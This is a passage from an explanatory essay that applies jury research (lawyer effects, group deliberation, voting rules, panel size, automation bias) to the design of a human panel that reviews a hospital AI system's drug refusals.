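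Many defendants changed lawyers later, and those who did may have had unusual cases. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment. Of those first assigned to the public defender, 19.5 per cent received life sentences, against 26.2 per cent of the rest, a difference of 6.7 points. But that assignment raised the chance of being represented by a public defender by only 44 percentage points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an instrumental variables estimate: a reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence for defendants whose representation depended on the assignment. After adjusting for defendants' backgrounds and charges, Anderson and Heaton put the reduction at 16 points, or 62 per cent.

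Public defenders also reduced expected time in prison by about 24 per cent. They made no clear difference to whether a defendant was convicted of at least one charge, by plea or at trial, which happened to about 80 per cent of both groups. They reduced murder convictions by an estimated 11 percentage points, but the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant without the adjustments, and it would not have been significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

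Most of the benefit may have come from bargaining. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many pleaded to lesser charges and so avoided a murder conviction and a life sentence. The public defenders must also have lost a smaller share of the cases they took to trial, because their clients pleaded guilty more often without being convicted more often overall. They may have argued those cases better or been better at choosing which cases to try, but the data cannot separate the two explanations. About a quarter of the defendants had also given up their right to a jury, so some of the trials had no jurors.

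In 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by a public defender and the other by an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients and 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients were acquitted of all charges. These counts come closer to measuring success at trial, but chance could produce a gap of that size, and the comparison groups defendants by the lawyers they ended up with.

*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied felony cases that were randomly assigned within the public defender's office in Las Vegas. Anderson and Heaton calculated from its results that each additional year of a lawyer's experience shortened sentences by about 1.7 per cent. The law school a lawyer had attended made no measurable difference. Abrams and Yoon also found signs that sentences varied partly because lawyers approached plea bargaining differently. Shem-Tov's *Make-or-Buy?* compared defendants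 in the same case in San Francisco and found that having a public defender reduced the chance of prison by 22 per cent.

These studies are good evidence that lawyers affect their clients' outcomes, but weak evidence about how easily a skilled lawyer can sway a jury. There is no plea bargaining before the hospital's panel, so much of what the Philadelphia defenders achieved has no counterpart there. But preparation matters in both settings. Anderson and Heaton's interviews suggested that the appointed lawyers did worse mainly because they prepared less, and an AI system that failed to check the 25 patients' records could lose a dispute it should have won.

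### Timing and instructions

Lawyers also have some control over when jurors hear the evidence, but findings on timing conflict and offer little guidance. Leippe and colleagues found in 2004 that expert testimony about eyewitnesses affected verdicts when it came after the other evidence. Earlier experiments, including one by Brekke and Borgida in 1988, found an effect only when the expert testified first. Early testimony may shape the story jurors build, while late testimony may be easier to remember. A hospital couldn't assume either order was fair to both sides.

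Judges can try to correct a misleading impression by instructing the jury, but this often fails. In a 2006 meta-analysis of experiments, Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence still influenced mock jurors after a judge told them to disregard it. Jurors tended to comply better if the judge explained why.

Instructions about how to evaluate evidence have done no better. American courts often use the Telfaire instructions, which list five factors to consider when judging an eyewitness. Wise and colleagues report that no study has found these instructions make jurors better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak. Edith Greene simplified them and explained how some of the factors affect accuracy, but her version only made mock jurors more sceptical. Bornstein and Hamm tried written copies, a change in the judge's manner and an interactive version, but none of these worked.

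### Strength of evidence and skill of advocates

According to Hans, the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor, whether judges or jurors rate the evidence. It is also the best predictor of the first votes that jurors cast in deliberation. This may seem to conflict with the fingerprint experiment, in which one defence witness cut convictions by more than half.

Both can be true, because how well a factor predicts verdicts depends on how much it varies from trial to trial. Suppose the jury's leaning depends on the strength of the evidence plus the difference in skill between the two lawyers, and that these are unrelated. The share of the variation in leanings that the evidence explains is:

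*V*ₑ / (*V*ₑ + *V*ₛ)

Here *V*ₑ is the variance of the strength of the evidence across trials, and *V*ₛ is the variance of the difference in skill between opposing lawyers. If opposing lawyers are usually about equally skilled, *V*ₛ is small. If *V*ₛ is a tenth of *V*ₑ, the evidence explains about 91 per cent of the variation. If the two variances are equal, it explains half. A lawyer who is much better than her opponent has the same effect on the jury in both situations, but when such mismatches are rare, they explain little of the variation across trials.

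Researchers' measures of the evidence also hide some of the lawyers' influence, because judges and jurors rate its strength after both sides have presented it. In Lempert's asbestos trial, the defence left a misleading claim unanswered. Jurors would naturally have rated the plaintiffs' evidence as strong, and the link between that rating and their verdict would have made it look as if they were following the evidence. Jurors may also rate evidence as strong because they have already decided to rely on it.

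The finding therefore gives some reassurance about panels when the advocates are evenly matched, but little when they aren't. Even if the hospital used the same AI model to argue both sides, arguing against the refusal would be easier because the patient has the better story.

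## What group deliberation adds and loses

Suppose four of the panel's five members side with the patient after hearing both AI systems, and the fifth thinks the refusal was right. She may be the only one who understood the statistics, in which case the panel will decide correctly only if she persuades the others. Or she may have misunderstood them, and the others need to keep their view. Discussion makes the panel more reliable only if its members tend to move towards the right answer.

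### The first-ballot majority

Kalven and Zeisel's team interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first vote. More than 90 per cent of the time, the jury returned the verdict that most jurors had favoured on that vote. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and consider this one of the most widely replicated findings in the field.

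Discussion may influence the verdict even when the majority on the first ballot wins. Reid Hastie and colleagues found that 28 per cent of juries voted as soon as they entered the jury room, but 35 per cent discussed the evidence at length first, so a first ballot may already reflect some deliberation. A majority may also win because its members make more arguments. In 1984 Garold Stasser and colleagues set up mock juries with two-thirds majorities and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the opposite verdict. Jurors changed their minds according to how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not how many people had favoured it at the start.

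People can think of many arguments for a wrong answer. If four members of a five-person panel side with the patient, they will probably produce more reasons than the fifth member can, whoever is right. First-ballot majorities lose in up to one trial in ten, but nobody knows how many of those reversals corrected a mistake.

### How a split becomes a verdict

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis introduced a way to model this process. A *social decision scheme* is a table of the probabilities that a group with a given initial split will end in each possible decision. To predict how often groups will reach a verdict, multiply the chance of each split by the chance that it leads to that verdict, and add up the results:

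*P*(verdict) = Σ *P*(split) × *P*(verdict given that split)

The last three columns below come from Devine and colleagues' pooled results for 1,662 six-person juries, most of them mock juries. The second column shows how often each split would occur if researchers drew jurors at random from a population in which half thought the defendant guilty.

| Initial split (guilty–not guilty) | How often it would occur | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
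|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5–1 | 9% | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 23% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 31% | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 23% | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 9% | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0–6 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Although individual jurors are evenly divided, these juries would convict about 25 per cent of the time, acquit 50 per cent and otherwise fail to agree. Real juries fail to agree much less often, but mock juries regularly tilt towards acquittal. In 1988 Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr combined 12 studies and found that two-thirds majorities got their verdict 67 per cent of the time when they favoured conviction and 94 per cent when they favoured acquittal.

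The strength of the tilt in court is less clear. Kalven and Zeisel had only ten evenly split juries, and half of them convicted. In a later field study, 71 per cent of 24 evenly split juries convicted. Kerr and MacCoun argue in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* (2012) that the coding of such field data tended to hide the tilt. When they corrected the data from three studies, real juries also leaned towards acquittal, though less than mock juries. They suggest that the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in experiments, which would leave less room for a tilt.

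MacCoun and Kerr trace the tilt to the rules that protect defendants, especially proof beyond reasonable doubt. The hospital's panel would have no such rule unless somebody gave it one. If the hospital told members to uphold a refusal unless the evidence against it was clear, the instruction might take effect twice. Each member would need stronger evidence before siding with the patient, and those who sided with her would find it harder to persuade the others. The panel could end up with a much lower *s* than the hospital intended.

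### When the truth wins

A majority matters less if one member can prove that it is wrong. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7. Only about 10 to 20 per cent of people solve the task alone, but small groups do much better. Someone who has seen the answer can explain that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could, and the others can check this.

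Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", because the group finds the right answer if any member does. If 15 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of five has a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of including at least one of them. If the group followed its initial majority instead, it would be right less than 3 per cent of the time.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished problems whose answer a member can demonstrate to the group from matters of judgement, such as ethical or aesthetic questions, where groups usually follow the majority. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, list Laughlin's four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

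1. The members share a system for evaluating answers, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to find the right answer.
3. Members who didn't find the answer can recognise it when somebody presents it.
4. Whoever has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When a problem only partly meets these conditions, a member who is right may need an ally. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked four-person groups to work out rules. The groups rejected implausible rules as well as the best of four people working alone, but recognised correct rules only as well as the second best.

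The hospital dispute contains both kinds of question. Any member can show the others from the records that the drug helped 3 of the 25 patients. A member who knows some probability can calculate how often chance would produce that result, but the others may have to take her word for it. She would find it even harder to show them how much the 25 patients should count against the 6,000, or whether the biological explanation is sound. Two specialists might settle those questions between themselves, so an answer can be demonstrable to one group and not to another. A dispute hard enough to need a panel will often fail the third condition, and then the majority will probably decide it.

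A group can also choose a wrong answer because it seems demonstrably correct. Kerr and colleagues argue that what persuades a group depends on the ideas its members share, whether or not those ideas are correct. They cite an experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins on the conjunction error, which is rating two things as more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. When three members of a four-person group had avoided the error individually, the group still made it 58 per cent of the time. Groups in which all four had avoided it made it 37 per cent of the time, though there were only 16 such groups.

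The argument that "six thousand patients are better evidence than twenty-five" could have the same appeal for the hospital's panel. It sounds obvious and takes a few seconds to say. A member who disagrees has to explain why a large sample of the wrong patients can mislead, and she may fail to persuade the others even if she is right.

### Facts that only one member remembers

So far the members have all had the same facts, but after a long hearing they may remember different ones. Suppose all five remember two facts that support the refusal: the drug helped only 4 per cent of the 6,000 patients, and the three successes among the 25 could be due to chance. Each member also remembers one fact against the refusal that the other four have forgotten:

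- The subtype produces large amounts of the protein that the drug attacks.
- A second hospital had similar success with the subtype.
- The three patients who improved had not responded to any other treatment.
- Several of the 22 who did not improve had stopped taking the drug early.
- This patient's test results resemble those of the three who improved.

All five members know the same two reasons to uphold the refusal, and each knows a different reason to overturn it. If every reason counts equally, each member favours upholding it, even though together they know five reasons to overturn it and only two to uphold it. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because nobody can see the better choice until the members pool what they know.

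Discussion may not bring out the missing facts. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she remembers, a fact that all five remember has an 83 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), while a fact that only one remembers has a 30 per cent chance. After the discussion, each member will on average know 2.2 facts against the refusal (her own and 1.2 of the other four) and two in favour of it. The case will look evenly balanced to her, although the full set of facts clearly favours the patient. Since all five agreed at the start, they may even vote without discussing it.

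In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups to choose between candidates for student president and found that discussion tended to strengthen the preferences members already had instead of bringing out new information. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research and found that groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the information that only some members had.

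Longer discussion may not get members to share what only some of them know. The Psychologist describes a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, in which groups that talked more tended to share less of this information. The problem does not seem to be a lack of effort. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave all the members the same goal and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the inferior option. People also judge new facts in light of their existing preferences. Experiments suggest that this alone would cause almost half of groups to miss the better choice, even if every relevant fact came out.

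These experiments probably overstate the danger for the hospital's panel. The researchers gave members different facts, whereas the two AI systems would address all five members together and could repeat any fact they seemed to have missed. Groups also neglect unshared facts less when they have few options, and the panel has only two. The danger is greater for things that no advocate mentions, such as one member's experience of nursing patients who hid that they had stopped taking a drug.

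### When groups magnify bias and when they shrink it

Group discussion can magnify individual biases, reduce them or leave them about the same. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies comparing the biases of individuals and groups, covering 15 kinds of bias, and all three results appeared among them. Magnified bias was the most common, but seven of the biases had been studied only once. Kerr and colleagues therefore used social decision schemes to work out when each result should occur.

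Suppose a photograph of the patient, which has no bearing on whether the drug will work, makes each member 10 percentage points more likely to side with her. If the panel of five always follows its initial majority, the effect on its decisions depends on how close the dispute is:

| Dispute | Members siding with the patient, without → with photograph | Panels overturning the refusal, without → with photograph |
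|---|---|---|
| Close | 45% → 55% | 41% → 59% |
| One-sided | 5% → 15% | 0.1% → 2.7% |

The 10-point bias grows to about 19 points in the close dispute and shrinks to less than 3 in the one-sided dispute. Following the majority exaggerates whichever way most people lean. In the close dispute, the photograph changes which side most people favour. In the one-sided dispute, most people favour the refusal with or without the photograph, so nearly all panels uphold it.

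This may explain a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller that seemed to show juries correcting their members' biases. Mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did, but the difference disappeared after ten minutes of deliberation. Kaplan argued that jurors mostly discuss the evidence, which then outweighs their irrelevant reactions. Kerr and colleagues show that majority influence alone would have had the same effect, because the evidence in the experiment was either strong or weak. Devine and colleagues likewise found that biasing information, such as hostile publicity before a trial, influences juries most when the evidence is neither strong nor weak.

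In MacCoun (1990), *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, the defendant's looks influenced mock jurors' judgements only after they had discussed the case. Kerr and colleagues report that the conviction rate among individual jurors was 12 points higher for the unattractive defendant than for the attractive one, a gap apparently too small to be reliable. Among four-person juries, the gap was 18 points. Of the juries that began evenly split, all four that judged the attractive defendant acquitted, compared with three of the ten that judged the unattractive one. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a bias can affect the discussion itself as well as the views that members bring to it. Jurors may have given the benefit of the doubt more readily to the defendant they found attractive.

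The calculation is different when the bias consists of ignoring something important. If a flaw in a study doesn't change any member's opinion, the panel starts with the same split it would have if the study were sound, and following the majority leads to the same decision. McAuliff and Duckworth's mock jurors barely reacted to an interviewer who knew the expected result, so a panel of five such people might overlook the problem too. Discussion can correct this only if it changes how members use the information, which sometimes happens. In a 1990 experiment by Wright and colleagues, people working alone to explain someone's behaviour ignored how many others had behaved the same way, but groups took it into account.

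The result for close disputes is the most troubling for the hospital. If the hospital screened out weak objections, the panel would hear mostly close disputes, in which an irrelevant photograph or a dislike of computers most influences a majority.

### What jurors learn from one another

Discussion can also help people understand evidence that confused them when they heard it. *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) describes the mitochondrial DNA study in more detail. In a Delaware courthouse, 480 people from the jury pool formed 60 mock juries and watched a video of an armed robbery trial. The researchers tested everyone's knowledge of the DNA evidence before and after deliberation, and found that discussion helped the less educated jurors most.

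Those jurors started with lower scores and had more room to improve, so the finding doesn't show that discussion teaches people with less schooling especially well. But it suggests that jurors who understood the evidence passed some of that understanding on. The influence of well-informed jurors in the Arizona recordings also suggests this, and Hans cites a mock jury study by Diamond and Casper in which people with relevant knowledge were more likely to lead.

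A panel may do worse than its best member because influence does not always follow knowledge. Devine and colleagues found that men and people of high social status talk more during deliberation. Juries usually choose a foreperson quickly, with little discussion of merit, and that person then does 25 to 35 per cent of the talking. Observers can also find it hard to tell a juror who understands the evidence from one who merely speaks about it confidently, so the Arizona recordings may make the link between knowledge and influence look stronger than it is.

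On problems with a clear right answer, groups generally do better than the average individual but worse than their best member. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at recalling the facts of a case and correcting their members' factual mistakes, but that serious misunderstandings of the law often survive deliberation. This fits Laughlin's conditions. A juror who misremembers a date will probably meet someone who remembers it correctly and can point to the testimony. But if everyone has misunderstood the judge's instructions, nobody can correct the others.

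The hospital's panel would probably catch the mistake if a member thought the drug had helped 3 patients out of 250. It might also become better at telling a strong argument from a weak one, as Salerno's mock jurors did when they compared the two experts after deliberating. But if none of the five members can tell whether the biological explanation is sound, they have no understanding to share, and the panel will probably side with whichever AI system persuaded most of them before deliberation.

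## Panel size, voting rules and shared errors

If five people aren't reliable enough, the hospital could seat more people and count their votes. In 1785 the mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, the majority of a large enough group is almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) restates the theorem in modern terms and explains why its conditions rarely hold.

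### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on two options, exactly one of which is correct, and the majority wins. Condorcet assumed two things about the members:

1. Each has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and *p* is more than one half.
2. Their votes are independent, so learning that one member is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

For an odd number of members *n*, the chance that the majority is correct is:

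*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

Here *k* is the number of members who vote correctly, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. As the group grows, *P* rises towards 100 per cent.

If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, these figures fall to 32, 25 and 2 per cent. Adding members therefore makes a panel more likely to be wrong when each member is wrong more often than right.

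For the hospital's purposes, members must also be right in more than half of the disputes where the AI was wrong and in more than half of those where it was right. If 5 per cent of disputed refusals are wrong, a member who always sides with the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, but a panel of a hundred such members would never correct an error.

The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. Suppose the panel's statistician is right 80 per cent of the time and the other four members 60 per cent. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, so the hospital would do better to let the statistician decide alone. To do this, however, the hospital must be able to tell who is most competent.

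### Majority or unanimity

The hospital could also change how many votes it takes to overturn a refusal. Suppose each of the five members is right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI was right. Each member then votes to overturn a wrong refusal with probability 0.6 and a correct one with probability 0.4. Under the break-even condition, the panel reduces errors only if the share of disputed decisions that are wrong exceeds *f*/(*s* + *f*).

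| Votes needed to overturn | *s* | *f* | Share of wrong decisions needed to break even | Errors left if 50 of 1,000 were wrong | If 200 were wrong | If 400 were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 32% | 32% | 317 | 317 | 317 |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 9% | 21% | 116 | 202 | 317 |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 1% | 12% | 56 | 193 | 375 |

A panel that must be unanimous corrects more decisions than it spoils when as few as 12 per cent of disputed decisions are wrong, but the net gain is small. If 200 of 1,000 disputed decisions are wrong, the unanimous panel corrects about 16 and wrongly reverses about 8 that were right. If 400 are wrong, majority rule is clearly better.

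When only 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, even a unanimous vote to overturn is more likely to be mistaken than correct. Each vote against the refusal multiplies the odds that it was wrong by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). Five such votes multiply the odds by about 7.6, which raises the chance that the refusal was wrong from 5 to 29 per cent.

A larger panel's vote could provide stronger evidence without being unanimous. If twelve such members voted independently and ten votes were enough to overturn, they would overturn about 8 per cent of wrong refusals, as the unanimous five do, but only 0.3 per cent of right ones. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) model criminal trials in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules* and similarly find that either a large jury without a unanimity rule or a small jury with one can maximise the accuracy of verdicts.

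These calculations assume that a panel upholds the refusal if it doesn't reach the required number of votes. In court, the prosecution may retry the case after a hung jury. *Juries in Flux* (Parisi and Singh, 2026) therefore studies jury size and retrial rates together, because both affect how often the process ends in a correct verdict.

A unanimous vote after discussion is also weaker evidence than five matching votes cast separately, because the first-ballot majority usually wins. If a lone dissenter on the hospital's panel always gave in, the 5-of-5 rule would work like the 4-of-5 rule, and the panel would overturn 9 per cent of correct refusals instead of 1 per cent.

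### When everyone hears the same arguments

The members' votes would not be independent even if they never spoke to one another and voted in secret. All five hear the same two AI systems, so a misleading claim that goes unanswered pushes them all towards the same mistake. A noisy or overheated hearing room could also impair everyone's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such influences common causes, and they usually make members more likely to be right or wrong together.

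Suppose three hearings in four are helpful, and each member is right 70 per cent of the time after one of these. The fourth is misleading, and each member is right only 30 per cent of the time. Nobody on the panel can tell which kind of hearing it was. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, as before, but adding members now achieves much less:

| Members | Majority right if votes are independent | After a helpful hearing | After a misleading hearing | All hearings together |
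|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% | 16% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | 8% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 75% |

Adding members to a panel cancels out the mistakes they make independently, but it doesn't remove an error they share. After a misleading hearing, a panel of 101 people is almost certain to get the answer wrong. The panel can't be right more than 75 per cent of the time, because only 75 per cent of the hearings are helpful.

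Changing the voting rule doesn't remove this limit. If hearings are equally likely to mislead whether the refusal was right or wrong, a unanimous panel of five overturns about 13 per cent of wrong refusals and 4 per cent of right ones. Such a panel helps only if more than 26 per cent of disputed refusals are wrong, compared with 12 per cent when votes are independent. In this example, no panel could help if fewer than a quarter were wrong, whatever its size or voting rule.

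The correlation between members' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members are always right or wrong together. In the example it is only 0.125. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated this correlation for panels of language models. They asked a model several times which of two responses was better and counted each answer as one juror's vote. On a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for one family of models (Qwen3) and between 0.66 and 0.71 for another (MiniMax).

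Yang and colleagues' formula for correlated votes predicted the accuracy of these panels to within 2 percentage points. The formula also implies that if five jurors were each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, their majority would be right about 60 per cent of the time, almost no better than a single juror.

Five people surely differ more than five answers from one model, so these correlations can't be taken as estimates for a human panel. Panels that combined different models are a closer comparison, and they also did worse than they would have with independent errors. The risk is greater for a hospital that replaces its panel with repeated runs of a model trained to predict human verdicts, because it could mistake agreement between runs for agreement between independent judges.

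### Six jurors or twelve

The hospital's panel would be too small to try a serious criminal charge in the United States. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a cinema manager's obscenity conviction because the jury had only five members. The Court had allowed juries of six in *Williams v. Florida* (1970). Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion in *Ballew* relied on research suggesting that smaller juries deliberate less effectively and reach less consistent verdicts. But *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* points out that no research then available had compared five jurors with six. The studies Blackmun relied on had mostly compared six with twelve.

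In Michael Saks's mock trials with students as jurors, twelve-person juries reached "correct" verdicts 83 per cent of the time and six-person juries 69 per cent. With former jurors, the figures were 71 and 57 per cent. Saks used "correct" to mean "the same", so the figures measure how consistently juries of each size reached the same verdict. If a misleading expert had fooled most people who heard the case, the larger juries would have been more consistently wrong.

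Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined 17 studies covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Twelve-person juries were more likely than six-person juries to include members of minority groups. They also deliberated longer, more often failed to agree, and may have remembered testimony more accurately. These differences could all affect accuracy, but none of them measures whether the verdicts were right.

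Saks and eleven other scholars summarised the research for the Supreme Court in their August 2026 *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026). The brief argues for one side, but its statistical point that small samples vary more than large ones is sound. It cites a calculation comparing juries' damages awards with the average award the whole community would make. More than two-thirds of twelve-person juries would come close to that average, compared with only half of six-person juries. The smaller juries would be four times as likely to make extremely high or low awards.

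A larger jury is therefore a better guide to what the community would decide after hearing the same evidence. This is a strong argument for larger panels on questions of value, such as what chance of benefit justifies an expensive drug, but a weaker one when the community could be wrong about the facts.

For factual disputes, the best reason to enlarge the panel is that a larger one is more likely to include somebody who understands the problem. Suppose one person in ten can see why a large sample of the wrong patients may mislead. If the hospital chooses members at random, its panels will include such people this often:

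| Members | At least one who understands | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 6 | 47% | 11% |
| 12 | 72% | 34% |

The last column matters because resisting a majority is much harder for a lone dissenter than for one with an ally. In *Williams*, the Court assumed that one juror against five was in the same position as two against ten. Calabresi and colleagues point out that the studies the Court cited had found the opposite. Even so, two people who understand the sample have to persuade the other ten.

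Six states allow juries of fewer than twelve for serious crimes, but the Supreme Court may soon change the rule that permits this. In June 2026 the Court agreed to reconsider Florida's six-person juries, and the docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026) lists oral argument for 13 January 2027.

### Voting strategically

The analysis so far assumes that each member votes for what she thinks is right. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that under a unanimity rule, jurors who want the correct verdict may have a reason to vote against their own judgment.

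Suppose overturning a refusal requires all five votes, and one member privately thinks the refusal was right. Her vote changes the result only if the other four vote to overturn, so she should assume they will when deciding how to vote. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time and the others vote honestly, their four votes are stronger evidence than her own opinion. Starting from even odds, she should conclude that the refusal is 77 per cent likely to be wrong and vote to overturn it.

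But the others can reason in the same way, and then their votes no longer show what they think. Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for an equilibrium, in which no juror could do better by changing how she votes. If we apply their model to five such members who start from even odds and consider both errors equally bad, a member who privately favours upholding the refusal votes to overturn it about 60 per cent of the time. The panel then overturns 41 per cent of wrong refusals and 25 per cent of right ones. Honest voting under the same rule would overturn only 1 per cent of right refusals.

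This is worse than a simple majority at telling wrong refusals from right ones, since the ratio of *s* to *f* is 1.7 instead of 2.2. With twelve members, wrongful overturns rise to 28 per cent. The equivalent error in a criminal trial is convicting an innocent person, which unanimity is supposed to prevent.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replies that the model leaves out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, so those who want the same outcome can tell one another what they think. In many courts an acquittal must also be unanimous, so a juror's vote can also matter when all the others favour acquittal, and their votes are then evidence of innocence. Adding either feature can make honest voting an equilibrium, and unanimity can then produce fewer mistaken verdicts than other rules.

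The hospital's panel would have the first feature but not the second, because a single vote to uphold would leave the refusal in place. The first feature is probably enough if members speak frankly, but a member who wants the patient to win whatever the evidence has a reason to hide her doubts, and discussion may not reveal them. Strategic voting also depends on what members believe at the start. If the member in the example thought that only 5 per cent of refusals were wrong, the other four votes would raise her estimate to just 15 per cent, so she would still vote to uphold.

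### Several small panels

Discussion makes members' opinions more alike, but it also gives each member more information. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested a way to get the benefit of discussion while keeping some independence. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers.

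A person who has no idea how tall the tower is may guess wildly, and a group can talk her out of it. Groups don't have that advantage in a yes-or-no dispute, and nobody was trying to mislead the audience that guessed the tower's height. Keeping groups separate could still help the hospital. Suppose it has 45 people available and, as before, one hearing in four misleads everyone present. If all 45 attend one hearing, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If the hospital instead divides them into nine panels of five, gives each panel its own hearing and follows the majority of the panels, it is right about 86 per cent of the time.

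This works only if each hearing goes wrong for its own reasons, for instance because the defending AI happened to miss a false claim. If the same AI models argue every hearing, they may well make the same mistakes each time. And if people find it obvious that 6,000 patients are better evidence than 25, most of the nine panels probably will too.

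## How lay people treat a decision made by an AI

Panel members may also share an attitude to the AI system before either side has argued. All five might assume that a computer must have got the numbers right, or that no computer should decide who gets treated. Either attitude pushes every vote the same way, and a larger panel doesn't cancel it.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes *automation bias* as relying too much on automated advice when other information should also count. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite, rejecting an algorithm's output too readily. Automation bias makes a panel less likely to overturn an AI's decision, whether that decision is right or wrong, and algorithm aversion makes it more likely to.

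Automatically rejecting an AI's decisions can do more harm than automatically deferring to them, because a panel that always defers is merely pointless, while one that always rejects makes every right decision wrong. Suppose a panel that is right 70 per cent of the time starts to uphold half of all refusals without weighing the arguments. It then overturns 35 per cent of wrong refusals and 15 per cent of right ones, so it does half as much good and half as much harm as before. If it instead overturns half of all refusals without weighing the arguments, it overturns 85 per cent of wrong refusals and 65 per cent of right ones. It then reduces errors only if more than 43 per cent of disputed refusals are wrong, compared with 30 per cent before.

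Researchers have found evidence of both attitudes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, although it notes that algorithm aversion had become so well known that business magazines advised companies on overcoming it. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that people overestimate what algorithms can do but also react too strongly to their mistakes. Someone could do both by trusting a system until she hears that it has failed, and the hospital's panel would hear that in every dispute. The same people can also defer too much in some cases and too little in others, as participants in the used-car experiment did.

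### Judges who can override an algorithm

The best field evidence comes from American courts, where algorithms estimate the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The judge sees the estimate but can ignore it. Bail judges are professionals who decide alone, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about a lay panel.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and the available studies do not suggest that judges rely on them too heavily. In one sentencing study, the algorithm's influence shrank over time.

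However, frequent overrides don't prove that judges distrust the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that shows why. An algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without payment in 1,891 cases, and the judge saw its recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
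|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Release without payment | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Both | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it 24 per cent of the time, but they would have departed from it about 30 per cent of the time without seeing it. On balance, seeing it changed their decision in only about one case in 18. (Judges who did not see the recommendations agreed with them 70 per cent of the time, a figure Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report for judges who did.) A hospital that counted how often its panel overturned refusals would likewise learn little about whether the panel was biased. It would also need to know what members would have decided without the AI's answer, and which decisions were right.

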